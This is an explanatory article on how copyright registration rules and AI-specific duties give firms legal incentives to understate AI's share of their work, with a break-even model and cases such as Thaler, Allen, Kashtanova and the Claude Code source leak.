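# Legal incentives to understate how much work AI systems do

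## How legal rules make it costly to say that AI did the work

A company registering the copyright in a training manual with the U.S. Copyright Office must use the form's "Author Created" field to describe what a human contributed. If an AI system wrote most of the manual and two employees corrected it, an accurate answer gives the company a claim to the corrections and little else. Leaving out the AI system nominally gives it a claim to the whole manual.

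Understating AI involvement means describing AI's share of a piece of work as smaller than it was. Organizations can have many motives for this, such as embarrassment, but in the case of the manual the motive comes from the law. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and to exclude from their claim any of it that is more than trivial. This exclusion, called a disclaimer, follows from the human authorship requirement, the rule that copyright protects only expression that a human created. The legal scholar Jacob Noti-Victor has written about the hidden AI authorship that may result. The same thing can happen in other fields of law.

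### Rights for human work and duties for AI work

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy and sell an original work, such as a text, a picture or the source code of a program. It covers the expression but not the ideas behind it. A patent covers the idea, if the invention is new, useful and not obvious and the applicant explains it to the public. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ko and Michel (2024) observe in *Testing the Limits of the IP Legal Regimes* that AI disturbs copyright and patents most directly, because both reward an act of creation. Trade secret law does not focus on creation, so it protects a secret recipe whether a chemist or a program found it.

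Copyrights and patents give the holder something valuable only if a person did the creative or inventive part. Other rules impose a duty only when software did the work. An automated-decision rule, for example, may require an employer or lender to notify people, or to offer them an appeal, when software makes or largely determines a decision about them. The European Union's AI Act requires transparency, data governance and human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Liability, the legal responsibility to compensate someone for harm, can have a similar effect if a court treats reliance on unchecked software as carelessness.

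Both kinds of rule encourage firms to understate AI's role, but firms tend to do so in different ways. A firm that wants a right reserved for human work has to claim it from an authority, so an understatement usually leaves a signed document. Avoiding a duty that applies only to AI use often requires no filing. For example, a firm can keep describing its hiring decisions as its recruiters' decisions.

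### Four ways to understate

The plainest way to understate an AI system's work is to make a false statement, such as naming an employee as the writer of text that a model produced. This is also the way the law most clearly forbids. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Copyrights -- False Representations*, knowingly making a false representation of a material fact in a copyright application is an offense.

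Vague wording is harder to catch, because a statement like "Our editorial team developed this manual with modern tools" is true of almost any manual. A small admission can also hide a larger use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels for AI content in social media, describes an uploader who gains credibility by admitting to removing a minor object from a picture when AI generated the whole picture. Such wording is usually lawful where nobody has a duty to be specific, although courts can treat a misleading half-truth as a misrepresentation.

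Silence is also usually lawful unless a rule requires disclosure. Copyright registration has such a rule, so an applicant who does not disclose the AI-generated part is in breach. Elsewhere, a firm can often decline to answer by citing trade secrecy. That reason may be sound, but Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that decision-makers also use such claims to shield choices that serve themselves at the public's expense, and that regulators should not accept the claims at face value.

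The last way is not to keep records. A firm that stores no prompts, drafts or logs cannot later tell which paragraphs AI wrote, and in most settings no law requires it to know, at least until it expects a lawsuit and must preserve evidence. Economists noticed this response to disclosure rules long before generative AI. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on when sellers reveal what they know, reports a theoretical result that a duty to disclose can lead sellers to collect less information if collecting it is costly. Its example is a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results.

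Missing records also make it harder to prove what an applicant knew. This matters because the sanctions in copyright law apply to applicants who *knew* that their information was wrong. The Supreme Court counts willful blindness as knowledge, but a court still needs evidence of it. Much of that evidence would come out in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents, including its prompts and AI logs, if those records exist.

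### When understating pays

In a simple model, a firm's incentive to understate AI's work depends on four quantities. Let H be the value of a right if the work passes as human-made, and D the value of whatever right remains if the firm discloses its use of AI. D can be more than zero because, under the Copyright Office's rules, a person who creatively selects and arranges AI-generated material, or heavily modifies it, can still claim copyright in that contribution. Let p be the chance that someone discovers an understatement, and S the sanction that follows.

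An honest firm gets D. A firm that knowingly understates keeps H with probability 1 − p. With probability p it loses the right altogether and pays S as well. If the firm cares only about the expected value, understating pays when

(1 − p)H − pS > D,

which rearranges to

p < (H − D)/(H + S).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the chance of exposure is lower than that, understating AI's role has the higher expected value. With the invented numbers H = 100, D = 30 and S = 40, the break-even probability is 70/140, or 0.5, so the firm gains by understating if the chance of exposure is below 0.5. If AI made the entire work, disclosure would leave no right at all, so D would fall to 0 and the break-even probability would rise to 100/140, or about 0.71.

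The pressure to understate therefore grows as more of the work is automated. The table shows the break-even probability for three levels of D and three levels of sanction. The numbers are again invented, and H is fixed at 100.

| | S = 0 | S = 40 | S = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly human work (D = 60) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Largely AI work (D = 30) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Wholly AI work (D = 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

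The column for S = 0 is more realistic than it looks, because the fine for a knowingly false statement in a copyright application is at most $2,500. The U.S. Department of Justice also notes that private parties cannot sue under that provision. For a commercially valuable program, S is therefore tiny compared with H, and almost all of the deterrence has to come from the threat of losing the right. That threat deters a firm that would still do reasonably well by telling the truth. It does very little to deter a firm whose product is wholly AI-made, since that firm would have had no right anyway and risks only the fine and its legal costs.

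The chance of exposure, p, is probably small for works whose owners never go to court and a good deal larger for works worth suing over. The U.S. Copyright Office receives roughly half a million applications a year, and Ko and Michel describe its examination of them as largely ministerial. It often has little evidence beyond what applicants write. In 2018 one applicant described a picture as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine", and the examiner refused registration based on that description. The danger is more serious if the owner later sues someone for copying, because the defendant has a motive to look into how the work was made and can use discovery to do so. If p were 0.1, a sanction would have to reach 600 to deter the firm with D = 30, and 900 to deter the firm with D = 0.

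Exposure does not always forfeit the whole right. A court may disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the accurate information would have led to a refusal. If a work mixes human and AI material, the Office may instead annotate the registration to narrow its scope. If exposure only reduces the right's value to D and adds the sanction S, the break-even probability becomes (H − D)/(H − D + S). With the original numbers this is 70/110, or about 0.64 instead of 0.5, so the milder consequence makes understating AI's role more attractive for partly human work. The two formulas agree for wholly AI-made work because D is zero.

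This second version also fits AI-only duties better. For these duties, H is the value of running a system free of the duty, D is its value after the firm has paid to comply, and a firm that is caught has to comply late and pay a penalty. But such duties tend to start at a threshold, so the gain from understating appears when the software's role becomes large enough to trigger the rule, rather than growing with each task the software takes over. A firm near the threshold therefore has a reason to describe its process as falling just below it.

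### Why silence does not give the firm away

According to a well-known argument, staying silent about AI's work shouldn't work, because people ought to see through silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with a seller of apples in closed boxes. A box can hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say less than the whole truth, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller can foresee this, and so does best to state the true number.

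Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavorable, and the salesman discloses everything. Economists call this process unraveling. The sellers with the best products disclose first, which makes those who stay silent look worse. The best of the silent sellers then have a reason to disclose, and so on.

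If the theory that firms voluntarily disclose favorable facts held for AI use, disclosure rules would be unnecessary. Firms whose staff wrote every word would say so, then firms whose staff wrote 90% of the words would do the same, and customers would assume that any firm that stayed silent was fully automated.

The argument does not carry over to claims about who wrote a text, mainly because it depends on the buyer being able to count the apples after opening the box. Grossman restricts it to guaranteed statements that an outside party can verify afterwards at no cost. Milgrom states that his result also requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so to detect concealment. Claims of authorship meet neither condition. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, points out that no reliable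 method separates AI-generated from human-written text after the fact. In one test, widely used detectors labeled more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated, and a major AI developer withdrew its own classifier because of low accuracy. When anyone can say "a person wrote this" at no risk, the careful human author gains nothing by saying it, so the unraveling never starts.

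Grossman's buyer assumes that a box with a blank label is empty. On an official form, a reader can instead take a blank as the answer most favorable to the applicant. An examiner who sees nothing under "Material Excluded" has no particular reason to suspect an omission, because most applicants once had nothing to put there.

People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders could reveal private information or stay silent. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Disclosure costs weaken the result further. In models with such costs that Dranove and Jin review, only sellers above some level of quality disclose.

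The remaining problem is similar to that of "lemons" in the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones pay an average price for both. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) applies this idea to hiring committees and journals. A researcher who discloses AI use bears the disadvantages alone, while everyone benefits from the better information, and the paper concludes that voluntary norms cannot fix this.

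### What the model leaves out

Firms also weigh how customers, colleagues and investors will react, which can strengthen or weaken the legal incentive to understate AI's work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a finding by BaHammam that readers who learned of AI assistance rated a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, a reaction that strengthens the incentive. Investors can weaken it by rewarding companies that appear to automate quickly, which gives those companies a reason to overstate. A firm that faces an examiner who wants human work and a shareholder who wants AI may prefer to say little to either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues more generally that non-disclosure can be the safe choice when the audience's preferences are uncertain.

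The formula also leaves out honesty. Many people fill in forms truthfully even when lying would benefit them, and a large organization needs several people to go along with a false statement, any of whom might later reveal it. The break-even probability measures how strong the temptation to lie is, but empirical evidence is needed to determine how often firms give in to it.

Courts are still deciding how much human input is enough, so H and D are both guesses for now. Ko and Michel stress that the copyright and patent offices leave the final decision on such questions to the federal courts. A firm may reasonably believe that its prompts amount to authorship even though the Copyright Office considers prompts alone insufficient.

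The model also assumes that the firm knows the true share and decides whether to report it. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, think this is often false for AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The user and the agent respond to each other's work, and after enough rounds it may be impossible in practice to attribute a given element to either. Mistakes are common even in simpler settings. One creator in the *Unspectacular Feed* study ticked "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images, and the paper does not treat this as evidence of deceit. A firm that cannot tell whether its staff contributed a third of a program or two thirds can choose the higher figure without lying, and that figure is worth more under a human-only right.

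## Copyright registration and the human authorship requirement

American copyright begins when a person writes a text down or saves a file. No application is needed, and many owners never deal with the U.S. Copyright Office. Registration is mostly useful in a dispute. The owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing for infringement. An owner can also usually collect attorney's fees and statutory damages (sums fixed by law, up to $150,000 for a willfully infringed work) only if the registration came before the copying. An applicant who conceals AI's role from the Office therefore gains a certificate whose value depends on how well it withstands challenge in court.

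### From application to certificate

Under the U.S. Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance, applicants whose work contains AI-generated material must use the Standard Application, the Office's general online form. They name the human authors and describe what those people contributed. They should not list an AI system, or the company that supplies it, as an author. If the AI content is substantial enough to need a disclaimer, they briefly describe it under "Material Excluded", for example as "text generated by artificial intelligence". Applicants who don't know what to write may state that the work contains AI-generated material and wait for the Office to contact them.

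The disclaimer is meant to be brief. In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit described below, the U.S. Copyright Office explains that applicants need not list their tools or work out what proportion of the work each one made. The Office presents the practice as an old one that has little to do with AI, since forms from as early as 1909 had a space for the new matter in a new version of a book. An honest disclaimer shows outsiders that AI made more than a trivial part of the work, but the entry can look the same whether AI wrote one chapter of a book or eleven out of twelve.

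An examiner then decides on the claim, relying on the application, the copy of the work that the applicant deposits, and any correspondence. The U.S. Copyright Office received 510,003 claims in fiscal year 2025 and registered 415,780, according to its *Annual Report FY 2025*, and 64% of all claims were electronic filings that needed no correspondence with the applicant. The Office has about 450 full-time staff for all of its work, according to *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (Perlmutter, 2026), a statement to a Senate subcommittee by the head of the Office. An examiner with questions can ask for prompts and earlier versions, and can then register the claim, offer to register a narrower one, or refuse. A refused applicant may ask for reconsideration twice and then go to federal court.

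If the owner registers a work within five years of first publication, the certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid and that the facts stated in the certificate are true. Suppose a publisher registers a manual as the work of its employees and later sues a competitor for copying chapter 3. The competitor would have to produce evidence that an AI system wrote the chapter before the publisher had to prove that a person did. If the publisher had disclaimed the chapter, the presumption would not cover it, and the competitor could probably copy it freely.

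### Whether prompts make the user an author

What an applicant has to disclaim depends on what counts as human authorship, and for many users of generative AI the question is whether their prompts count. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office compared the user to a client who tells a commissioned artist what to depict but leaves the artist to decide how. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) keeps to this view, concluding that prompts alone do not give the user sufficient control over the expression, given how generally available technology currently works. People can still claim their own text or drawings where these remain perceptible in the output, as well as their creative changes to the output or arrangement of it. Using AI to assist human creativity, rather than replace it, does not affect protection.

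The main evidence for the U.S. Copyright Office's view is that the same prompt can produce very different results. In its 2026 court filing, the Office cites the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", for which the image generator Midjourney produced twelve pictures that differed in the pitcher's shape, the shade of green and the color of the owl's eyes. Since the same words led to all twelve, they did not determine the details of any of them. Midjourney warned users in its documentation that the generator would randomize whatever they left out, and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

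Critics reply that photographers hold copyright in pictures that depend heavily on luck. The Office answers that a photographer's copyright covers only what reflects their own choices, such as the pose and the lighting. That answer seems fair for a picture made from a single sentence, but it is weaker for newer tools. The Office notes that some models released in early 2025 let a user edit an image repeatedly in plain English, and says the lawsuit does not concern them. Someone who has given such a model two hundred specific corrections has a better claim to authorship, and less to lose by describing the process accurately.

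### Thaler, Kashtanova and Allen

In 2018, Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture that he described as autonomously created by an algorithm. He listed an AI system called the Creativity Machine as the sole author and claimed no creative contribution of his own. In March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register the picture. The court reasoned that many parts of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are human. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, for example, and some rights pass to the author's widow or children.

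The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). The appeals court had left open how much human direction is enough, because Thaler had never claimed any. Reed Smith's *DOJ files SCOTUS brief opposing Thaler's bid*, a law firm's summary, notes that the government stressed this point when it urged the justices not to take the case. Thaler wanted a ruling on machine authorship, so being open about the AI's role served his purpose. Someone who only wanted a copyright on the same picture would have had good reason to understate that role.

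Kristina Kashtanova did not mention AI when applying to register the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kashtanova had written the text and generated the pictures with Midjourney, using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts by their own account. The Copyright Office registered the book in 2022, then learned about Midjourney from social media posts and started to cancel the registration. In February 2023 it decided that Kashtanova was the author of the text and of the arrangement of pictures and words, but not of the individual images, and replaced the certificate with a narrower one. This left Kashtanova with roughly the rights an accurate application would have secured, which is the milder of the two consequences in the break-even model.

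Jason Allen applied in September 2022 to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He named himself as the sole author and disclosed no AI. But the prize had attracted national press coverage, and the Copyright Office learned that he had used Midjourney. Allen then told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, chosen one of the results, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He would not reveal the prompts.

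The examiner thought that Allen's edits added new creative authorship and offered to consider registering them if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. Allen refused, lost twice on reconsideration and sued in September 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office now says that he "likely could have successfully registered the Work" with a disclaimer, but that registration would have covered only his edits. The Office describes the edits as modest and the final picture's subjects, poses, composition and lighting as nearly identical to Midjourney's. A copyright in the edits would not have stopped other people from reproducing almost everything in the picture.

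Both sides in *Allen v. Perlmutter* finished their written arguments in early 2026, and no ruling appears to have been reported by early December. IP & Media Law Updates expects the decision to be the first to directly address how much human direction is enough. A second suit, filed in May 2026, may be harder for the Office. It concerns an image Ankit Sahni made by having AI software render his photograph of a sunset in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The photograph is Sahni's own work and is still visible in the image, so it isn't obvious what a disclaimer should exclude.

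Neither Kashtanova's nor Allen's silence proves an intention to deceive, since both applied before the Office had issued its guidance on AI. It is more informative that the Office learned of the AI use through publicity in both cases. If an applicant also keeps quiet in public, the examiner has much less evidence of AI use.

### Whether copyright law rewards concealment

Noti-Victor (2025), in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, argues that copyright law gives producers part of their incentive to hide their use of AI. Producers of films, books and music earn money by controlling who may copy their works, and disclosing AI use can endanger that control. Noti-Victor expects producers to conceal more as courts and the Copyright Office confirm that only human work qualifies for copyright.

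His opening example is *Secret Invasion*, a Marvel Studios series. Shortly after its premiere in June 2023, the director revealed that AI had generated the visuals of the opening credits. Some viewers called this unethical for a wealthy studio at a time of labor disputes over AI, and others called it lazy. Marvel then said that AI was just one of many tools its artists had used and that nobody had lost a job over it.

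That statement is a good example of vague wording but weaker evidence about copyright. Marvel was answering angry viewers, and nothing in Noti-Victor's account suggests that the company was worried about losing rights in the credits. The legal stakes were probably small anyway. A studio that uses an AI-generated title sequence keeps the copyright in the series' scripts, performances and editing, so it would give up little by disclaiming the sequence. Noti-Victor's legal argument is strongest where AI made most of what people would pay for.

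The legal and reputational motives are connected, though, because copyright registrations are public. Noti-Victor points out that anyone can easily search for the ones that mention AI. A studio cannot tell the Office about its use of AI in confidence, so a disclaimer that barely reduces its legal protection may still hurt its reputation if a journalist finds it.

### What an inaccurate application risks

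The main sanction is that a court can disregard the certificate under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act. The defendant has to prove that the applicant knew of the inaccuracy and that the Copyright Office would have refused registration if it had known the truth. The court must ask the Office whether it would have refused.

The Supreme Court made the first condition harder to prove in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric company, had registered 31 designs in a single application. The rules allowed this only if it had first published them together, but it had initially offered some of them only to particular customers. The company said it had not realized this broke the rule. The Court held that an honest mistake about the law excuses an inaccuracy, just as an honest mistake about the facts does. It added that judges need not believe an applicant who claims such a mistake, and may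 infer knowledge from circumstances such as the applicant's experience and the complexity of the rule.

A film studio with its own copyright lawyers would struggle to persuade a judge that it had never heard of the 2023 guidance, though a self-published novelist might succeed. The studio could instead say that it sincerely believed its prompts made it the author. Until a court decides how much prompting is enough, it is hard to call that belief dishonest, so the uncertainty over authorship weakens the sanction for not disclosing AI-generated content. But the excuse is incomplete, because the guidance requires applicants to disclose such content, and a studio can do that while disagreeing with the Copyright Office about who the author is.

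It is also debatable whether the Office would have refused registration. It refused Allen's whole claim because he would not narrow it. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. The case did not involve AI, but it is probably the nearest precedent because the same duty of exclusion covers AI-generated material. An owner could answer that the Office would have asked for a disclaimer and registered the rest, as it did for Kashtanova. Even an owner who loses this argument keeps the copyright in the human-made part and can file a new, accurate application, but usually cannot recover statutory damages or attorney's fees for copying that had already begun.

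The Office can also cancel a registration itself if the applicant left out essential information. It generally will not consider a competitor's request for cancellation, so it largely has to discover these omissions on its own. Lauriat and Brauneis observe in *Cancelling Copyrights* that courts can cancel invalid patents and trademark registrations but not invalid copyright registrations. A certificate that one court has disregarded may therefore stay in the public record. The small criminal fine for a knowingly false statement adds little to the applicant's risk.

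Owners who did not disclose AI-generated material can correct the record with a supplementary registration, which narrows the claim by disclaiming that material. This is sensible for people who misunderstood the form, but it may also encourage owners to say nothing at first and correct the record if a lawsuit becomes likely. A correction at that point would invite questions about why they had not disclosed the material originally.

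No court appears to have ruled yet on a section 411(b) challenge alleging that a registration was inaccurate because it failed to disclose AI material. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* lists 44 replies to courts' questions about inaccurate registrations, dating from 2009 to April 2026. Fourteen of them came after the 2023 guidance. An AI case could be among them, since the case names don't show what each dispute was about. One of the fourteen, the Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights to Request* (2025), concerned a man's claim, contradicted by a Finnish court, to be a joint author of the film *Iron Sky*.

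At its 2025 pace, the Office would have registered about 1.3 million claims in the period covered by those fourteen replies. That is roughly one reply per 90,000 registrations. The risk is certainly higher for works valuable enough to sue over, and because copyright suits take years, challenges to recent registrations may still be coming. But for an ordinary certificate, the chance of this kind of scrutiny looks very small.

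Defendants can also argue, without relying on section 411(b), that no person wrote or drew the part they copied. Either way, they need the owner's records. *Disney v. Midjourney* is a suit over the use of film studios' characters. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) describes how Midjourney sought documents about the studios' own development and use of generative AI, and a magistrate judge limited what it could obtain. Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* reports that the district judge questioned those limits. The argument was about licensing markets and fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and not about the accuracy of any registrations. But documents that a studio has to hand over for that argument may also raise doubts about its registrations.

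### The 7,000 disclaimers

Thousands of applicants do disclose AI-generated material. Perlmutter told the Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims with disclaimed AI-generated material and planned further guidance on disclaimers later in the year. Schliep (2026), in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*, reported the total as more than 6,000 in April 2026. In January 2025 the Office had counted only hundreds of works with AI-generated material.

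If the Copyright Office registered claims at its 2025 pace throughout, the 7,000 disclaimers amount to about 0.5% of its registrations since the 2023 guidance. Over 6,000 of them must date from after January 2025. The Office would have registered around 540,000 claims in that period, so the recent share is a little over 1%.

Neither percentage measures how often applicants disclose AI material that they should disclaim. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many registered claims contain such material, and the Office has no such count. The result depends heavily on this missing number. If, hypothetically, 2% of recent claims (about 10,800) contained such material, more than half of the applicants concerned would have disclosed it, but if the share were 10%, only about one in nine would have.

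Even without that number, the 7,000 registrations show that some applicants disclose AI use despite the incentive to hide it. They are weaker evidence of honesty about heavily automated works. Authors who wrote a book and generated its illustrations with AI can disclaim the illustrations and still register the text. But the Office would refuse an honest application for an entirely AI-generated book, because the applicant has nothing to claim. Such a book can enter the register only if the applicant misdescribes it or the examiner makes a mistake, so the register contains almost no honest records of fully automated works.

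### Different incentives in Britain and China

In the United Kingdom, a computer-generated work with no human author can still have copyright. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author. Protection lasts 50 years from the making of the work, compared with the author's life plus 70 years for an ordinary book or picture. A British company that admits that AI wrote its manual can therefore still claim copyright in the whole manual. The UK also has no copyright register, so the question of whether AI wrote a work is unlikely to come up before a dispute.

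Even in Britain, where copyright can protect computer-generated works that have no human author, there is some reason to understate AI's role. Copyright in human work usually lasts longer, and lawyers disagree about whether a work without a human author can meet the originality requirement. The government has also been considering repealing the British rule since a consultation that opened in December 2024, and repeal would bring the incentive closer to the American one.

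Chinese courts also look for a human contribution, but they have been more willing than the U.S. Copyright Office to find it in prompts. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in a picture of a young woman that the plaintiff had generated with Stable Diffusion, an image model. The plaintiff showed the court how he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings, and the court treated those choices as his intellectual contribution.

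Courts have rejected claims that lacked such evidence. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang ruled against a designer who claimed copyright in AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair, because the designer could neither supply the original records nor reproduce the process. The Beijing court has since turned down a claimant who offered only a simulation, made afterward, of how a picture was created.

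These rulings give Chinese creators a reason to keep their prompts and drafts, which an American applicant might prefer to discard. Claimants can still exaggerate, for instance by presenting a lucky result as a deliberate choice, but a court that has the logs can check. However, the pressure to keep records depends on the AI use coming to light, because a claimant who passes off a generated picture as hand-drawn doesn't have to prove a creative process with the software unless somebody asks whether AI was used.

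## Ownership of software code written by AI

American law treats source code as a literary work, so the human authorship requirement applies to a program as it does to a novel. But software companies seldom register their code. A commercial program may change many times a day, and the law firm Vorys warns that pausing to submit a snapshot of one version can take away the speed a business wanted from AI coding. A company that skips registration never has to fill in the "Material Excluded" field, so it can go for years without telling any authority what AI did.

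Copyright still matters to such a company. It can use copyright to make a website remove stolen code. Its licenses also rely partly on copyright, because a contract alone wouldn't bind people who never agreed to it. Anyone who buys the company will also want to know that it owns its main product.

Copyright leaves other people free to imitate what a program does, so the company has less to lose than it may sound. KJK's *Who Owns AI-Generated Work?* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a court comparing two programs first filters out unprotectable parts, such as methods of operation, and compares only what remains. In the break-even model, the gap between H and D is small for a company whose rivals would write their own version anyway. The gap is larger for a company that fears exact copying, as happened to the AI company Anthropic in the spring of 2026.

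### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with its AI model, Claude. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included a debugging file in a routine update of the tool. Companies usually scramble their code before they ship it, but this file, called a source map, made it possible to recover the original. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, quickly noticed it, and within hours copies of about 512,000 lines of code were circulating on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

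According to Fortune (2026), the leak exposed the "harness", the software around the AI model that directs its use of other tools and sets limits on its behavior. The leak did not include the model itself. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

Anthropic then used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets a copyright owner send a hosting site a takedown notice. The site usually removes the material promptly because doing so protects it from liability, and no judge reviews the claim first. GitHub treated one leaked copy and everything linked to it as a single network and disabled more than 8,100 repositories, or project folders (PiunikaWeb, 2026). One developer lost a repository that contained no leaked code, only a small edit he had proposed to Anthropic's public material. Within hours, Anthropic cut its request to one repository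 and 96 copies of it, according to Jenkins (2026) in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*.

Overnight, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin had used Codex, a coding tool from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language, Python. Claw-Code, as the rewrite was called, received 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub in a day and was still online at the end of April.

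Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the rewrite infringes anything. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, points out that studying someone's code and writing something similar is generally lawful. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, meaning an adaptation that needs the owner's permission. Companies that imitate a program traditionally protect themselves by having one team study it and another, which has never seen it, write the replacement. That separation is hard to show when one AI tool can do both jobs overnight. But the dispute matters only if Anthropic has a copyright in the original.

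### What Anthropic's staff had said about the code

Before the leak, Anthropic's staff had said publicly that Claude wrote nearly all of the code. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posted that "pretty much 100%" of his team's code came from Claude Code and the model Opus 4.5. He said he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months, and had submitted 22 sets of changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Mike Krieger, the chief product officer, said that "Claude is being written by Claude." Chat GPT Is Eating the World collected these remarks three days after the leak in *Will Anthropic stop boasting its "100% vibe coded" computer programs*.

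If a developer who had posted the leaked code answered the takedown with a counter-notice, GitHub would have to restore the repository within 14 business days unless Anthropic sued. Before suing, Anthropic would need to apply to register the code and decide what to disclaim. If it disclaimed what Claude wrote, it might have little left to enforce. If it disclaimed nothing, the developer could challenge the certificate under section 411(b), using Cherny's posts as evidence that the company knew the application was inaccurate. American courts generally let a party use statements that an opposing company's managers made about their own work.

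The developer could also claim that Anthropic sent a false takedown notice, but that claim would be harder to win. The sender is liable only if it knowingly misrepresented something, and a company can honestly believe that it owns AI-written code while the law is unsettled.

Anthropic could also answer the posts. Cherny was describing a recent period, but an earlier version of the tool had leaked just over a year before. Jenkins cites a report that Claude wrote around 90% of Claude Code. If that share applies to the leaked lines, people wrote roughly 51,000 of them. Even where Claude wrote the lines, people may have decided how the program should fit together. An opponent would probably have to go through the files one at a time.

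No court appears to have ruled on the leaked code. Ball suggests that Anthropic may not want to pursue such a case aggressively. A takedown notice provides much of the practical benefit of a copyright without anyone examining who the author was, and Anthropic would lose that advantage by suing.

### Lee's advice to stop boasting

In response to the leak, Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called it "a really bad idea" for any company to boast, before the federal courts have reviewed the Copyright Office's position, that AI wrote all of its programs. The boasts are about "vibe coding", in which a person describes the program they want in ordinary language and AI writes the code. A company can follow Lee's advice by saying nothing, which isn't lying, but the public then learns less about how much of the company's code AI writes.

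Some evidence suggests that firms react this way. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Have businesses, AI engineers finally stopped boasting about their 100% vibe coded* (2026) repeats a recollection by Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who represented Stephen Thaler, that many drug developers used to advertise on their websites that their AI generated new drugs. After Thaler's case, Abbott says, "all that stuff fell off the internet". This is one of the few direct claims that companies changed their public descriptions of AI's role because of a legal ruling. But it is one lawyer's recollection, without a count or named companies. Archived copies of the websites could show whether he is right.

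The evidence about software is mixed. On May 5, *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (Jahner, 2026) reported Lee's comment to Bloomberg Law that boasts like Anthropic's had diminished since the leak. A day later, beSpacific's *Vibe Coding Authorship* (2026) quoted Lee as still surprised by how openly Anthropic was boasting. By then Cherny had gone further, saying there was "no more manually written code anywhere at the company". Anthropic has kept publishing figures on AI-written code since.

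Anthropic had the most obvious legal reason to stay quiet about how much of its code AI writes, but it did not, probably because it sells the tool that wrote the code. Saying that its own engineers no longer write any code by hand advertises that tool. A bank that uses Claude Code to build its internal systems would get no such benefit from a similar statement, and it would lose almost nothing by following Lee's advice.

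### Whether people can still be authors of AI-written code

Lee also thinks the Copyright Office's test for prompts is wrong. The Office compares repeated prompting to re-rolling dice. In his essay "Vibe Coding Authorship", Lee replies that courts have long recognized another kind of authorship, that of selecting and arranging elements in an original way. An engineer might decide that a program needs separate modules for memory, permissions and outside tools, work out how they should connect, and have an AI system write each one. Lee thinks the engineer can be the author of that structure without typing any of the code.

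The Copyright Office accepts that a person can select and arrange AI-generated material creatively, so the disagreement is mostly about whether someone who shapes a program through prompts has done the selecting and arranging.

Even if Lee is right, the resulting copyright would be "thin", as he concedes, and would cover only nearly identical copies. Anthropic could probably use it against the exact copies of the leaked code on GitHub but not against the Python rewrite. It may also cover less than Lee hopes, because programmers often choose a structure for efficiency, and courts exclude functional choices from protection. In case thin protection proves inadequate, he wants Congress to consider a limited new right for AI-written programs. Companies could claim that right without understating AI's role, as long as it didn't depend on how much of the work humans did.

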